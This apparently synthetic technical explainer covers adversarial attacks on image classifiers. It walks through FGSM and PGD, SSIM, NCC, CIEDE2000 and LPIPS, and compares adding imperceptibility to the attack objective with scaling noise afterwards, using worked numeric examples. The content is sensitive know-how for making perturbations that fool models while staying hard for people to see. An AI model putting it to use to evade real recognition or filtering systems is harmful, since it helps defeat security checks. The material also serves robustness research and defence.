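# Putting imperceptibility into an adversarial attack's objective, compared with scaling the noise afterwards

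## What is an adversarial example, and where does imperceptibility enter its making?

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, a program that names the object in a photograph may answer "panda", then "gibbon" after changes to the pixels so small that a person comparing the two versions would struggle to find them. Researchers study such inputs partly because attackers might use them, against a face-recognition gate for instance, and partly because they show how differently these programs and people respond to the same image. Much of the interest depends on the change being hard to see. An attacker can keep it hard to see in two broad ways, either by finding a change that works and then scaling it down, or by making visibility part of the search from the start.

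The model under attack is a classifier, nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image x, gives each possible label a score, and picks the label with the highest score. The loss J measures how poorly the classifier's output matches the correct label y. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute this gradient directly. In a transfer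 attack, the attacker computes it on another model and hopes that the resulting attack also works on the target.

The perturbation δ, also called the noise, is the difference between the altered image and the original. The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, usually measured by the L∞ norm, which is the biggest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value change by up to 16 levels. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack makes the model give a wrong answer.

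### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way to use the input gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, and takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Near x, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each change times its gradient. If no value can change by more than ε, each term is largest when the change is ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the formula this way, as the exact solution to the attacker's problem when a linear approximation replaces the network.

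The sum also has many terms, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and an average gradient size of m, changes whose signs all match the gradient's raise the loss by about 1,054m, on the straight-line approximation. Random signs would typically shift it by about 3m, in either direction. This is why a tiny change can have a large effect when random noise of the same size has almost none. Goodfellow and colleagues used this budget, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, in their panda demonstration on the network GoogLeNet. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the picture, with the network's confidence at 57.7% in "panda" before the change and 99.3% in "gibbon" after.

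A straight line is a poor guide to a curved function once the step gets large. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the Inception v3 network. The smallest budget they tried, 2 levels out of 255, already halved the network's accuracy. Raising the budget then bought almost nothing until about 32 levels, and accuracy neared zero only towards 128, where the noise had wrecked the picture for people too. Their remedy was to take many small steps, recompute the gradient each time, and clip the result back into the budget after every step. At a budget of 16 this meant 20 steps of one level each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), the name that stuck:

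$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues also start the search from random points within that limit, so they can run it many times on one image and compare where it ends up.

### Two ways to state the problem

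FGSM and PGD both address what one can call the budget problem, which is to do as much damage as possible within a fixed distance:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The alternative is the minimum-distance problem. The attacker insists on a wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces one, under some distance D:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x+\delta,\,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{the model's answer on } x+\delta \text{ being wrong}$$

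With a budget, the attacker knows the size of the change in advance but not whether it will fool the model. Under the minimum-distance formulation, a successful search always fools the model, but the size of the change varies. Balda and colleagues note that FGSM, which uses a budget, may fail to change the model's answer, while DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, may return a change that people can see.

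Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, point out that solving the minimum-distance problem amounts to solving the fixed-budget problem for every budget at once. If the nearest image that fools the model lies at distance 5, then budgets of 5 or more can succeed on that image and smaller ones cannot. Across a set of images, the share with a nearest distance of at most ε is the best success rate any attack could reach at ε. In practice neither kind of attack finds the true optimum, because the loss of a neural network has many peaks and valleys, so the equivalence is exact only for ideal solvers. This is still why a fair comparison of two attacks needs both success rate and distance, since an attack that makes smaller changes may be failing more often.

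### Three points of entry

An attacker may consider visibility only after finding a δ that fools the model, and then multiply δ by a factor below 1. With FGSM, picking a smaller ε has the same effect, because the sign pattern does not depend on ε. The attacker can repeat this until the model classifies the image correctly again, then use the last version that fooled it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this refinement and notes that it searches only along the sign vector, so the result may not be the least visible change available. Scaling makes the noise fainter by the same proportion everywhere, so it cannot move noise from a clear sky into a hedge, where it would be harder to see.

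Visibility can also enter during the search, through PGD's projection. The projection changes nothing until a step would carry some value past the limit. It then stops that value from going further while others may still move, so later gradients are computed at a point that depends partly on the limit, and the final pattern can depend on it too. Running PGD again at half the budget therefore gives a new perturbation, which need not be the old one at half strength. However, the objective treats every perturbation inside the budget as equivalent, even though they can look markedly different, as Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. Gradient methods push a large share of the values to ±ε, and Dai and colleagues attribute the visible colour speckle and the ringing around edges to those values.

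The remaining option is to write visibility into the objective, so that the attack minimises a sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x+\delta,\,x) + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

In this sum, f is small when the model is wrong, and the constant c sets the trade-off between fooling the model and staying close to the original. Every step now follows two gradients, one towards a wrong answer and one back towards the original image. The optimization therefore discourages changes that add a lot to D but have little effect on the model, even if they would have fitted inside a budget. If D reflects human vision, the noise can end up where people are least likely to notice it. A later section covers how to choose c.

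PGD's projection falls between putting imperceptibility in the objective and scaling the noise afterwards. It acts during the search, as an objective term does, so it can shape the perturbation. But it limits only size, as scaling does, and doesn't account for which changes of a given size people would see. For most purposes, running PGD with a smaller budget belongs with scaling, since the attacker adjusts only magnitude. A constraint that uses a different measure can belong with the objective approach instead. The attack in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) still has a bound ε, but it applies to LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, so the shape of the allowed region depends on a perceptual measure.

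When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image from MNIST (digits) or CIFAR10 (small photos), the runs ended at nearly the same loss but in very different places, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another. If many unrelated perturbations fool the model about equally well, an attacker can probably choose among them by appearance without weakening the attack much. They did not compare the perturbations' appearance, so this is an inference.

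### From pixel norms to human sight

Distance was in the objective from the start of the modern literature. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a wrong label of their choosing. (Their weight is on the size, so a larger value means a fainter change, the reverse of the formula above.) On 64 images for the network AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, under two levels out of 255. They can't be credited with the first attack of any kind, because Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade several common classifiers in the same period, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first came out in 2013. FGSM then dropped the distance from the objective and kept only the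 budget, for speed. Carlini and Wagner (2016; presented at a security conference in 2017) put it back in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with an attack for each of three norms: L0 (how many pixels change), L2 (Euclidean distance) and L∞. Their attacks reached 100% success on networks whose defence had cut earlier attacks' success rate to 0.5%.

All of these distances are pixel norms, which add up or compare differences without regard to where in the picture they fall. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no such metric matches human perception perfectly and left a better one to future work; Mądry and colleagues did much the same. Later work changed the distance D. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) proposed a score that first aligns the two images and then applies SSIM, a structural similarity index, and suggested it as an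 explicit constraint on attacks. By 2020 Rony and colleagues could list attacks that used SSIM, the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000 or LPIPS, all of which kept the weighted-sum form.

The case for the change rests on experiments with people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants increase a perturbation one level at a time until they just noticed it, and kept data from the 42 of 68 who passed attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 62 levels, but noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. At any given strength, the two perturbations are the same size under every pixel norm, because they alter the same number of values by the same amount. On the same photograph, the median participant noticed a shift over a large central square at 12 levels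 and one over a small rectangle at 35. An L∞ budget of 16, which Dai and colleagues still describe as standard in 2026, would allow both shifts at 16 levels, though the median viewer would see the first and miss the second.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran a blunter test of whether people could still name the object in an altered image. They made two sets of altered CIFAR10 images, all at an L2 distance of 6 from the originals, steering one set towards high SSIM and the other towards low. People labelled 89% of the high-SSIM set correctly, close to their 93% on unaltered images, but only 57% of the low-SSIM set. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels and the low-SSIM set was deliberately bad, so the result shows what a norm permits rather than what ordinary attacks produce. Images can also look alike despite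 a large L2 distance. The paper gives examples of slightly rotated or shifted images that look like their originals but lie at an L2 distance of at least 15.8 from them.

### What defenders and attackers have at stake

Defenders face the same problem because their guarantees use the same distances. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, the inner step finds the worst perturbation inside an allowed set and the outer step adjusts the weights to classify that case correctly. The resulting robustness is guaranteed only within that set. If the set is too narrow, an attacker can evade the defence by rotating the picture slightly. If it is too wide, Sharif and colleagues warn, training may force the network to give the original label to images that people would now label differently. For this reason, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses a perceptual distance, in the hope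 that the defence will also hold against kinds of attack it was not trained on.

How much attackers care about imperceptibility is open to dispute. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that papers on defences have mostly assumed a need for stealth without naming a situation that requires it. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, and will accept cropping or a film of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this case, where the content has to survive, from cases where the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original and cases where it only has to avoid suspicion. Similarity measures best fit the indistinguishable case, because they all compare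 an image with its original. A real inspector may never have seen the original, as Sen and colleagues concede about their own experiment.

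## How do similarity measures score a change to an image?

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on picture quality, where engineers wanted to measure how badly compression had damaged an image. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) proposed it in *Image Quality Assessment* as a replacement for the mean squared error, which averages the squared pixel differences regardless of the image they occur in. They reasoned that people look mainly for the structure of objects, which stays the same when the lighting changes. SSIM therefore compares two images in small windows and scores brightness, contrast and pattern separately in each one.

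### SSIM, window by window

Take a window of the original image x and the same window of the altered image x′. Write μ and μ′ for the average pixel values of the two windows, σ and σ′ for their standard deviations, and σₓₓ′ for their covariance, the average product of the two windows' deviations from their own means. The three factors are

$$\text{brightness}=\frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1},\qquad \text{contrast}=\frac{2\sigma\sigma'+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2},\qquad \text{structure}=\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma\sigma'+C_3}$$

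The brightness factor equals 1 when the two averages match and falls as they move apart, and the contrast factor does the same for the standard deviations. The structure factor is high when pixels brighter than average in one window are also brighter than average in the other. The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very flat. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual choices are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² = 6.5025, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² = 58.5225 and C₃ = C₂/2. Wang and colleagues call 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary, but SSIM's performance barely changed in their tests when they varied them. On a 0-to-1 scale, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009, and using the 0-to-255 constants by mistake gives a score near 1 for almost any noise.

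SSIM is the product of the three factors. Because C₃ is half of C₂, the contrast and structure factors merge into one fraction:

$$\text{SSIM}=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}}_{S_1}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}}_{S_2}$$

The SSIM score is 1 only when the two windows are identical. It can drop below zero if the change reverses the pattern. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives −0.9964 as the lowest possible structure factor, which occurs when a black-and-white checkerboard is compared with its inverse.

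In the standard version, the window covers 11 × 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights that make the centre count most, and it moves across the image one pixel at a time. The final score is the average over all positions. A 224 × 224 image has 45,796 positions if every window must fit inside it.

SSIM implementations do not always follow this procedure. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares the common ones and reports that the video tool FFMPEG uses an 8 × 8 window with equal weights and moves it four pixels at a time, while the library LIBVMAF keeps the 11 × 11 Gaussian window but shrinks large images first. SSIM scores from attack papers that used different implementations are therefore not exactly comparable.

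The formula takes one value per pixel, so a colour image requires a choice about how to handle its three channels. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021), the score for a colour image is the average of separate scores for red, green and blue, and Rony and colleagues average the channels too. Other programs convert the image to grey first, so some colour changes barely affect the score. For example, raising red by 20 levels and lowering green by 10 moves the grey value by less than a fifth of a level. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99 this way, and recommends against using SSIM on colour images.

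### Four pixels, two changes

A window of four grey pixels can show how the score behaves. The original values are (100, 120, 140, 160), weighted equally, so the mean is 130 and the variance is 500. A uniform shift adds 10 to every pixel, while a zigzag adds (10, −10, 10, −10), giving (110, 110, 150, 150). The two changes are the same size under every pixel norm.

The uniform shift raises the mean to 140 and leaves the variance alone. S₂ is exactly 1, and

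$$S_1=\frac{2\cdot130\cdot140+6.5025}{130^2+140^2+6.5025}=\frac{36{,}406.5}{36{,}506.5}\approx0.997$$

The zigzag leaves the mean at 130, so S₁ is 1, but it lowers the variance to 400 and the covariance with the original is also 400:

$$S_2=\frac{2\cdot400+58.5225}{500+400+58.5225}=\frac{858.5}{958.5}\approx0.896$$

(Dividing by three instead of four in the variance, as Wang and colleagues do in their introductory definition, gives 0.894.)

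The reason for the gap is easier to see after some rearranging. Hameed and György, and also Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, write each factor as 1 minus a squared error divided by the energy of the two windows. In terms of the perturbation δ, with window mean μ_δ and variance σ_δ², this says

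$$1-S_1=\frac{\mu_\delta^2}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1},\qquad 1-S_2=\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}$$

The numerator is 100 for both changes. The denominator is 36,506.5 for the uniform shift and 958.5 for the zigzag, so the zigzag lowers SSIM 38 times as much. SSIM still measures squared error, but it splits the error into a shift in the window's average and a disturbance of its pattern, then divides the first by the window's existing brightness and the second by its existing contrast.

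*Understanding SSIM* criticizes SSIM for being so closely related to mean squared error. It cites Dosselmann and Yang, who dropped the constants from SSIM and compared it with mean squared error computed in the same windows. Across a range of images, the proportion of variation the two measures shared was between 0.93 and 1. This counts against treating SSIM as a model of the eye, but the division in SSIM is still useful to an attacker because it makes the penalty for noise depend on where the noise is added.

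Suppose an attack changes every pixel by 8 levels, half of them up and half down. In a flat piece of sky, σ is zero and SSIM falls to 58.5/122.5, or about 0.48. In a piece of hedge with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise gives about 0.98, provided that it is unrelated to the leaves. The brightness factor is similarly more sensitive in dark areas than in light ones. A difference of 2 levels gives 0.62 against pure black and 0.99997 against pure white, though a viewer would struggle to see either. Venkataramanan and colleagues connect the division to Weber's law, the finding that the smallest visible change in a stimulus is roughly proportional to the stimulus itself. A later section discusses how far this matches what people see in attacked images.

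Wang and colleagues altered a full photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210. SSIM was 0.990 for a uniform shift in brightness and 0.917 for stretched contrast, but 0.775 for scattered black and white specks, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression. In another test, they added random noise to a crop of the same picture, with a mean squared error of 2,500 (a typical change of 50 levels), which gave an SSIM of 0.302. They then followed the gradient of SSIM while holding the error fixed. Raising SSIM this way took it to 0.934, with the local structure well preserved, and lowering it took it to −0.541, with the contrast reversed in places. The experiment didn't involve a classifier, but it is good evidence that a gradient method can rearrange noise of a fixed size to produce a very different SSIM score.

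### Turning SSIM into a distance

An attack that minimises the change to an image needs a measure that is zero for identical images, so some attacks use 1 − SSIM. Pochimireddy and colleagues start from √(1−SSIM), so limiting this distance to ε is the same as requiring SSIM to be at least 1 − ε². The distance is 0.052 for the uniform shift and 0.323 for the zigzag.

It is not a distance in the strict sense, because it can break the triangle inequality: the direct route between two images may come out longer than a detour through a third. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, proved that √(1−S₁) and √(1−S₂) each obey the inequality, and so does the combination √(2−S₁−S₂). The combination differs from √(1−SSIM) only when brightness and pattern both change, since

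$$1-\text{SSIM}=(1-S_1)+(1-S_2)-(1-S_1)(1-S_2)$$

and the last product vanishes if either part does. On 1,700 distorted images from a standard test set, Brunet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between SSIM and the score built from the combination. It rose to 0.994 when they kept only the most common distortions, most of which leave the local average brightness roughly alone. Attackers gain something practical from the separation, because the two parts are better behaved in optimisation than their product.

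### Correlation

Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) is the Pearson correlation between the pixel values of two images:

$$\text{NCC}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(x'_i-\bar{x}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-\bar{x}')^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the whole image. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) use 1 − NCC to control the visible damage in an attack on programs that locate objects in pictures. They chose it partly because it takes less computation than SSIM. A photographic negative has an NCC of −1 with its original, so the range is wider than the 0 to 1 they give.

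NCC is nearly the same as SSIM's structure factor. Setting C₃ to zero in that factor leaves the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which is the Pearson correlation within the window. On the four-pixel patch, the zigzag has an NCC of 400/√(500 × 400) = 0.894 and a structure factor of 0.901, and the difference is entirely due to C₃. NCC lacks SSIM's other two factors, so it ignores uniform changes in brightness and contrast. Subtracting the averages removes any constant added to every pixel, and dividing by the spread removes any scaling of the contrast. The uniform shift therefore has an NCC of exactly 1. So does doubling the patch's contrast to (70, 110, 150, 190), which moves the outer pixels by 30 levels and has an SSIM of 0.805. An attack constrained only by NCC could brighten a picture or wash it out without lowering the NCC until pixels began to hit 0 or 255, so it also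 needs a limit on pixel change.

There is a less obvious loss. Pham and colleagues compute one correlation for the whole image, whereas SSIM works in windows. Geometrically, NCC is the cosine of the angle between the two images after each has had its average subtracted, and for a small angle θ the quantity 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2. This gives

$$1-\text{NCC}\approx\frac{\|\delta_\perp\|_2^2}{2\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

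where δ⊥ is the part of the perturbation that is neither a uniform shift nor a change of contrast. The denominator is a single number for the entire picture. Noise in the sky and noise in the hedge cost the same, so a whole-image correlation term does much the same job as a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm, with brightness and contrast exempt. Computing NCC in windows would restore the sensitivity to place, but in a flat window the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is where SSIM's constants earn their keep.

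NCC can also stay close to 1 when noise changes every pixel. In an image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 60, adding noise of 8 levels that is unrelated to the image gives an NCC of 0.991, and noise of 16 levels gives 0.966.

### Colour difference and network features

CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time. Rony and colleagues describe how to convert the red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. The conversion includes a cube root, which makes equal steps in CIELAB look more nearly equal to a viewer than equal steps in light intensity. Image files seldom record how the camera produced their colours, so the conversion assumes a standard screen and daylight white. CIEDE2000 then combines the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue, correcting for people's greater sensitivity in some parts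 of the space than in others. Rony and colleagues describe a difference below 1 as generally imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 as visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 as visible at a glance.

An attack scores an image by combining the CIEDE2000 colour differences of all its pixels, each calculated without regard to neighbouring pixels. If the four-pixel patch holds greys on a standard screen, the uniform shift averages about 3.5 per pixel and the zigzag about 3.6. CIEDE2000 barely separates these two changes, which SSIM rates 38 times apart, because it measures how far each colour moved and ignores the pattern. Its advantage is in colour images, where it can tell a shift in blue from an equally large shift in green.

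LPIPS stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. According to the formula in *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on a different kind of attack, it passes both images through a pretrained network and takes the features at each position from several layers. It then normalises the features, takes the squared difference at each position, averages over positions and adds up the layers, using weights trained on human judgements of which images look alike. Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, and larger values mean the images are less alike. Rony and colleagues use AlexNet as the network. There is no short hand calculation for LPIPS, because the result depends on millions of trained numbers and on a much larger area than four pixels.

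### At the original image the penalty has no slope

The table adds a version of the zigzag at half strength, (5, −5, 5, −5).

| | Uniform shift | Zigzag | Zigzag halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Euclidean norm | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| SSIM | 0.997 | 0.896 | 0.975 |
| 1 − SSIM | 0.0027 | 0.1043 | 0.0254 |
| √(1−SSIM) | 0.052 | 0.323 | 0.159 |
| NCC | 1 | 0.894 | 0.976 |
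| CIEDE2000, average per pixel | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Halving the zigzag halves the norms and the colour difference, but divides 1 − SSIM by 4.1 and 1 − NCC by 4.4. The expressions for 1 − S₁ and 1 − S₂ explain why. The perturbation enters the numerators squared, and while it is small the altered window's mean and variance in the denominators stay close to the original's. Replacing them with the original's gives, for each window,

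$$1-\text{SSIM}\approx\frac{\mu_\delta^2}{2\mu^2+C_1}+\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{2\sigma^2+C_2}$$

This is a quadratic form in δ, a weighted sum of squares and products of the pixel changes, with weights that depend only on the original image. It gives 0.094 for the zigzag and 0.024 for the halved version, compared with true values of 0.104 and 0.025.

A quadratic has zero slope at its minimum. SSIM's gradient is also zero at the original image without any approximation, because SSIM is differentiable and reaches its maximum when the two images are identical. The gradients of 1 − NCC and of LPIPS in the squared form above are zero there too.

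When an attack starts from the unaltered image, the similarity term has zero gradient there, so the fooling loss alone sets the direction of the first step, however large the term's weight. A one-step attack such as FGSM would therefore produce the same noise with or without the term. A built-in similarity measure needs at least two steps, or a different starting point, to affect the noise. After the first step, the term's gradient grows in proportion to the noise. It opposes the noise most strongly in flat windows, where the weight on σ_δ² is 1/58.5, compared with 1/3,258.5 in a window with a standard deviation of 40.

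Existing attacks deal with the zero gradient at the original image in different ways. Rony and colleagues' attack starts at the original, takes its initial direction from the fooling loss alone, and chooses the step length so that the distance rises by a preset amount, 0.00003 for 1 − SSIM and 0.001 for LPIPS. Hameed and György start one version of their attack from a zero perturbation and another from the result of an older attack, where the SSIM gradient is nonzero. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* describes an LPIPS attack that starts from the original with a small amount of noise added.

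√(1−SSIM) grows in proportion to δ near the original, as the table shows, so it has a kink there, like the absolute value function at zero. *Understanding SSIM* shows this for the brightness factor, whose square-root form has the absolute difference |μ − μ′| in its numerator. The gradient is therefore undefined at the original, and a program that mechanically applies the chain rule divides by zero there. CIEDE2000 is a distance of the same type, with a kink that squaring removes. An attacker who wants a smooth objective should therefore minimise 1 − SSIM or the squared colour difference.

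The quadratic approximation fails first in flat windows, where the exact penalty is σ_δ²/(σ_δ² + 58.5) and can never exceed 1. Noise of 8 levels gives 0.52, and doubling it to 16 gives 0.81, an increase of about 1.6 times instead of four. The gradient pushing the image back towards the original is strongest at √(58.5/3), or about 4.4 levels, and weakens beyond that. In textured windows, the penalty stays bowl-shaped up to higher noise levels. Brunet and colleagues proved that 1 − S₂ is convex (it curves upwards in every direction) at least until the noise reaches about 0.73 times the window's own standard deviation, which for the four-pixel patch is 16 levels. If an attack starts with heavy noise, the SSIM term's gradient is therefore already weak in flat areas such as sky, so the term is poorly suited to removing noise there.

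## What does scaling the noise afterwards change, and what does it leave as it was?

Scaling the noise afterwards does not require the gradient of a similarity measure, so it does not matter that this gradient is zero at the original image. The attacker only has to find the smallest scale at which the finished perturbation still fools the model.

### Searching for a multiplier, or rerunning the attack

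Suppose a model classifies an image x correctly but misclassifies x + δ, where δ is the perturbation an attack has returned. To find the smallest multiplier of δ that still works, the attacker first tests the halfway point, x + 0.5δ. If the model is still wrong there, the attacker assumes that the smallest working multiplier lies between 0 and 0.5; otherwise, it lies between 0.5 and 1. Each test halves the interval and takes one forward run. Ten tests narrow the interval to about a thousandth, which is usually finer than an image file can record. FGSM noise of 16 levels has only 16 whole-number strengths, so four tests are enough to choose among them.

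This bisection relies on the model going from right to wrong only once as the multiplier grows. If the model is wrong between multipliers of 0.3 and 0.4, right from 0.4 to 0.6 and wrong again above 0.6, the test at 0.5 sends the search upwards and it settles on 0.6, although 0.3 would have been enough. Trying many strengths in turn avoids most of this risk. *Gradient-based attacks*, a documentation page for the Foolbox attack library, describes an FGSM that tries a series of step sizes along the same gradient-sign direction.

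The other method reruns the whole attack at different budgets. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works, then runs a binary search between them. It allows ten runs and 2,000 model queries per image, or about 200 queries per run. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed list of budgets and keeps the smallest successful distortion for each image. Dai and colleagues call a smaller budget the most obvious way to make an attack less visible, and sweep the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 as the baseline for their own method.

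Searching for the noise scale separately on each image removes excess noise that a shared budget leaves in. If one image needs 3 levels of noise and another needs 15, a shared budget of 16 gives the first more than five times what it needs. A sweep that reports only averages at each budget keeps that excess.

*DeepSearch* (2019) bisects for the smallest limit at which its noise, clipped to that limit, still fools the model. It then looks for a different perturbation within that limit, and repeats both steps until the search fails. Clipping generally gives a different result from scaling. For example, clipping the changes (16, 4, −2) to a limit of 4 gives (4, 4, −2), while scaling them to the same limit gives (4, 1, −0.5). The two agree on FGSM noise, where every change has the same size.

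### A straight line keeps the pattern

Multiplying δ by s moves the altered image along the straight line back to the original. The signs of the changes, the mix of colours and the fineness of the grain stay the same. If the sky accounts for 80% of the noise's measured visibility at a multiplier of 0.5, it still accounts for about 80% at 0.25.

Rerunning an attack with a smaller budget can produce a different noise pattern from scaling down the original result, as an invented model with two pixels shows. Its loss is 10δ₁ + δ₂(δ₁ − 3). PGD with steps of one level always raises the first pixel. It lowers the second at the start, because the gradient there is δ₁ − 3, but raises it once the first pixel has moved past 3 levels. With a budget of 8, the attack passes through (3, −3) and ends at (8, 8). Scaling that result down to a limit of 2 gives (2, 2), with a loss of 18. Rerunning with a budget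 of 2 gives (2, −2), with a loss of 22. The rerun reaches a higher loss by lowering the second pixel, which scaling cannot do because it keeps the sign of each pixel's change.

But the rerun produced (2, −2) only because that pattern raises the loss, and it would have done so even if the pattern had been the more visible one. Rerunning also differs from scaling only if the gradient changes along the way. If the gradient w were the same everywhere, PGD would return ε·sign(w) at every budget (given enough steps), so rerunning and scaling would give the same result.

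### What the fixed direction costs

Scaling the noise cannot change its direction, and a simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that, near the original image, a perturbation δ raises the score of a wrong answer relative to the right one by wᵀδ, and that the answer flips once this increase reaches b. Suppose also that we measure visibility by δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The quadratic approximation to 1 − SSIM has this form.

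The least visible perturbation minimises δᵀMδ subject to wᵀδ = b. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Mδ, must be a multiple of w, so δ points along M⁻¹w:

$$\delta^*=\frac{b\,M^{-1}w}{w^\top M^{-1}w},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{b^2}{w^\top M^{-1}w}$$

An attacker who follows w and then scales it until it just reaches the gap ends at

$$\delta=\frac{b\,w}{w^\top w},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{b^2\,w^\top M w}{(w^\top w)^2}$$

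Dividing the second cost by the first gives the price of ignoring M:

$$\frac{(w^\top M w)(w^\top M^{-1}w)}{(w^\top w)^2}\;\ge\;1$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the vectors M^{1/2}w and M^{-1/2}w, whose inner product is wᵀw.

Let M = diag(1, 9), so that a change to the second pixel is penalised nine times as heavily as the same change to the first, and let w = (1, 1), so that the model responds equally to both. With a gap of 10, scaling w gives (5, 5), with a penalty of 25 + 9 × 25 = 250. The best perturbation is (9, 1), with a penalty of 81 + 9 = 90, so scaling gives a penalty 2.78 times as large. This is the worst case for this M, because the Kantorovich inequality caps the factor at (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, here 9. The better perturbation has a larger maximum change (9 levels against 5) and a larger Euclidean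 length (9.1 against 7.1), so an attacker who judged by either norm would pick the more visible noise.

Scaling the noise afterwards loses nothing if w is an eigenvector of M, because M⁻¹w then points the same way as w. This holds for every w if M treats all directions alike. For example, if w = (0, 1), the model responds only to the second pixel, so the noise has to go there, even though M weights changes to that pixel nine times as heavily as changes to the first. The noise may then be easy to see, but no other perturbation with the same effect on the model is less visible as measured by M.

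The same reasoning applies on a larger scale, using SSIM's weights for flat and textured windows. Suppose an image is half flat sky and half hedge, with a standard deviation of 40 in the hedge, and a linear model is equally sensitive to every pixel. Noise of 8 levels everywhere, raising half the pixels and lowering the other half in a pattern unrelated to the leaves, gives an average SSIM of about 0.73, and nearly all of the loss comes from the sky. Putting 16 levels in the hedge and none in the sky has the same effect on the model but raises SSIM to about 0.96. To reach 0.96, the even noise has to be scaled down to about 2 levels, which leaves roughly a quarter of its effect on the model.

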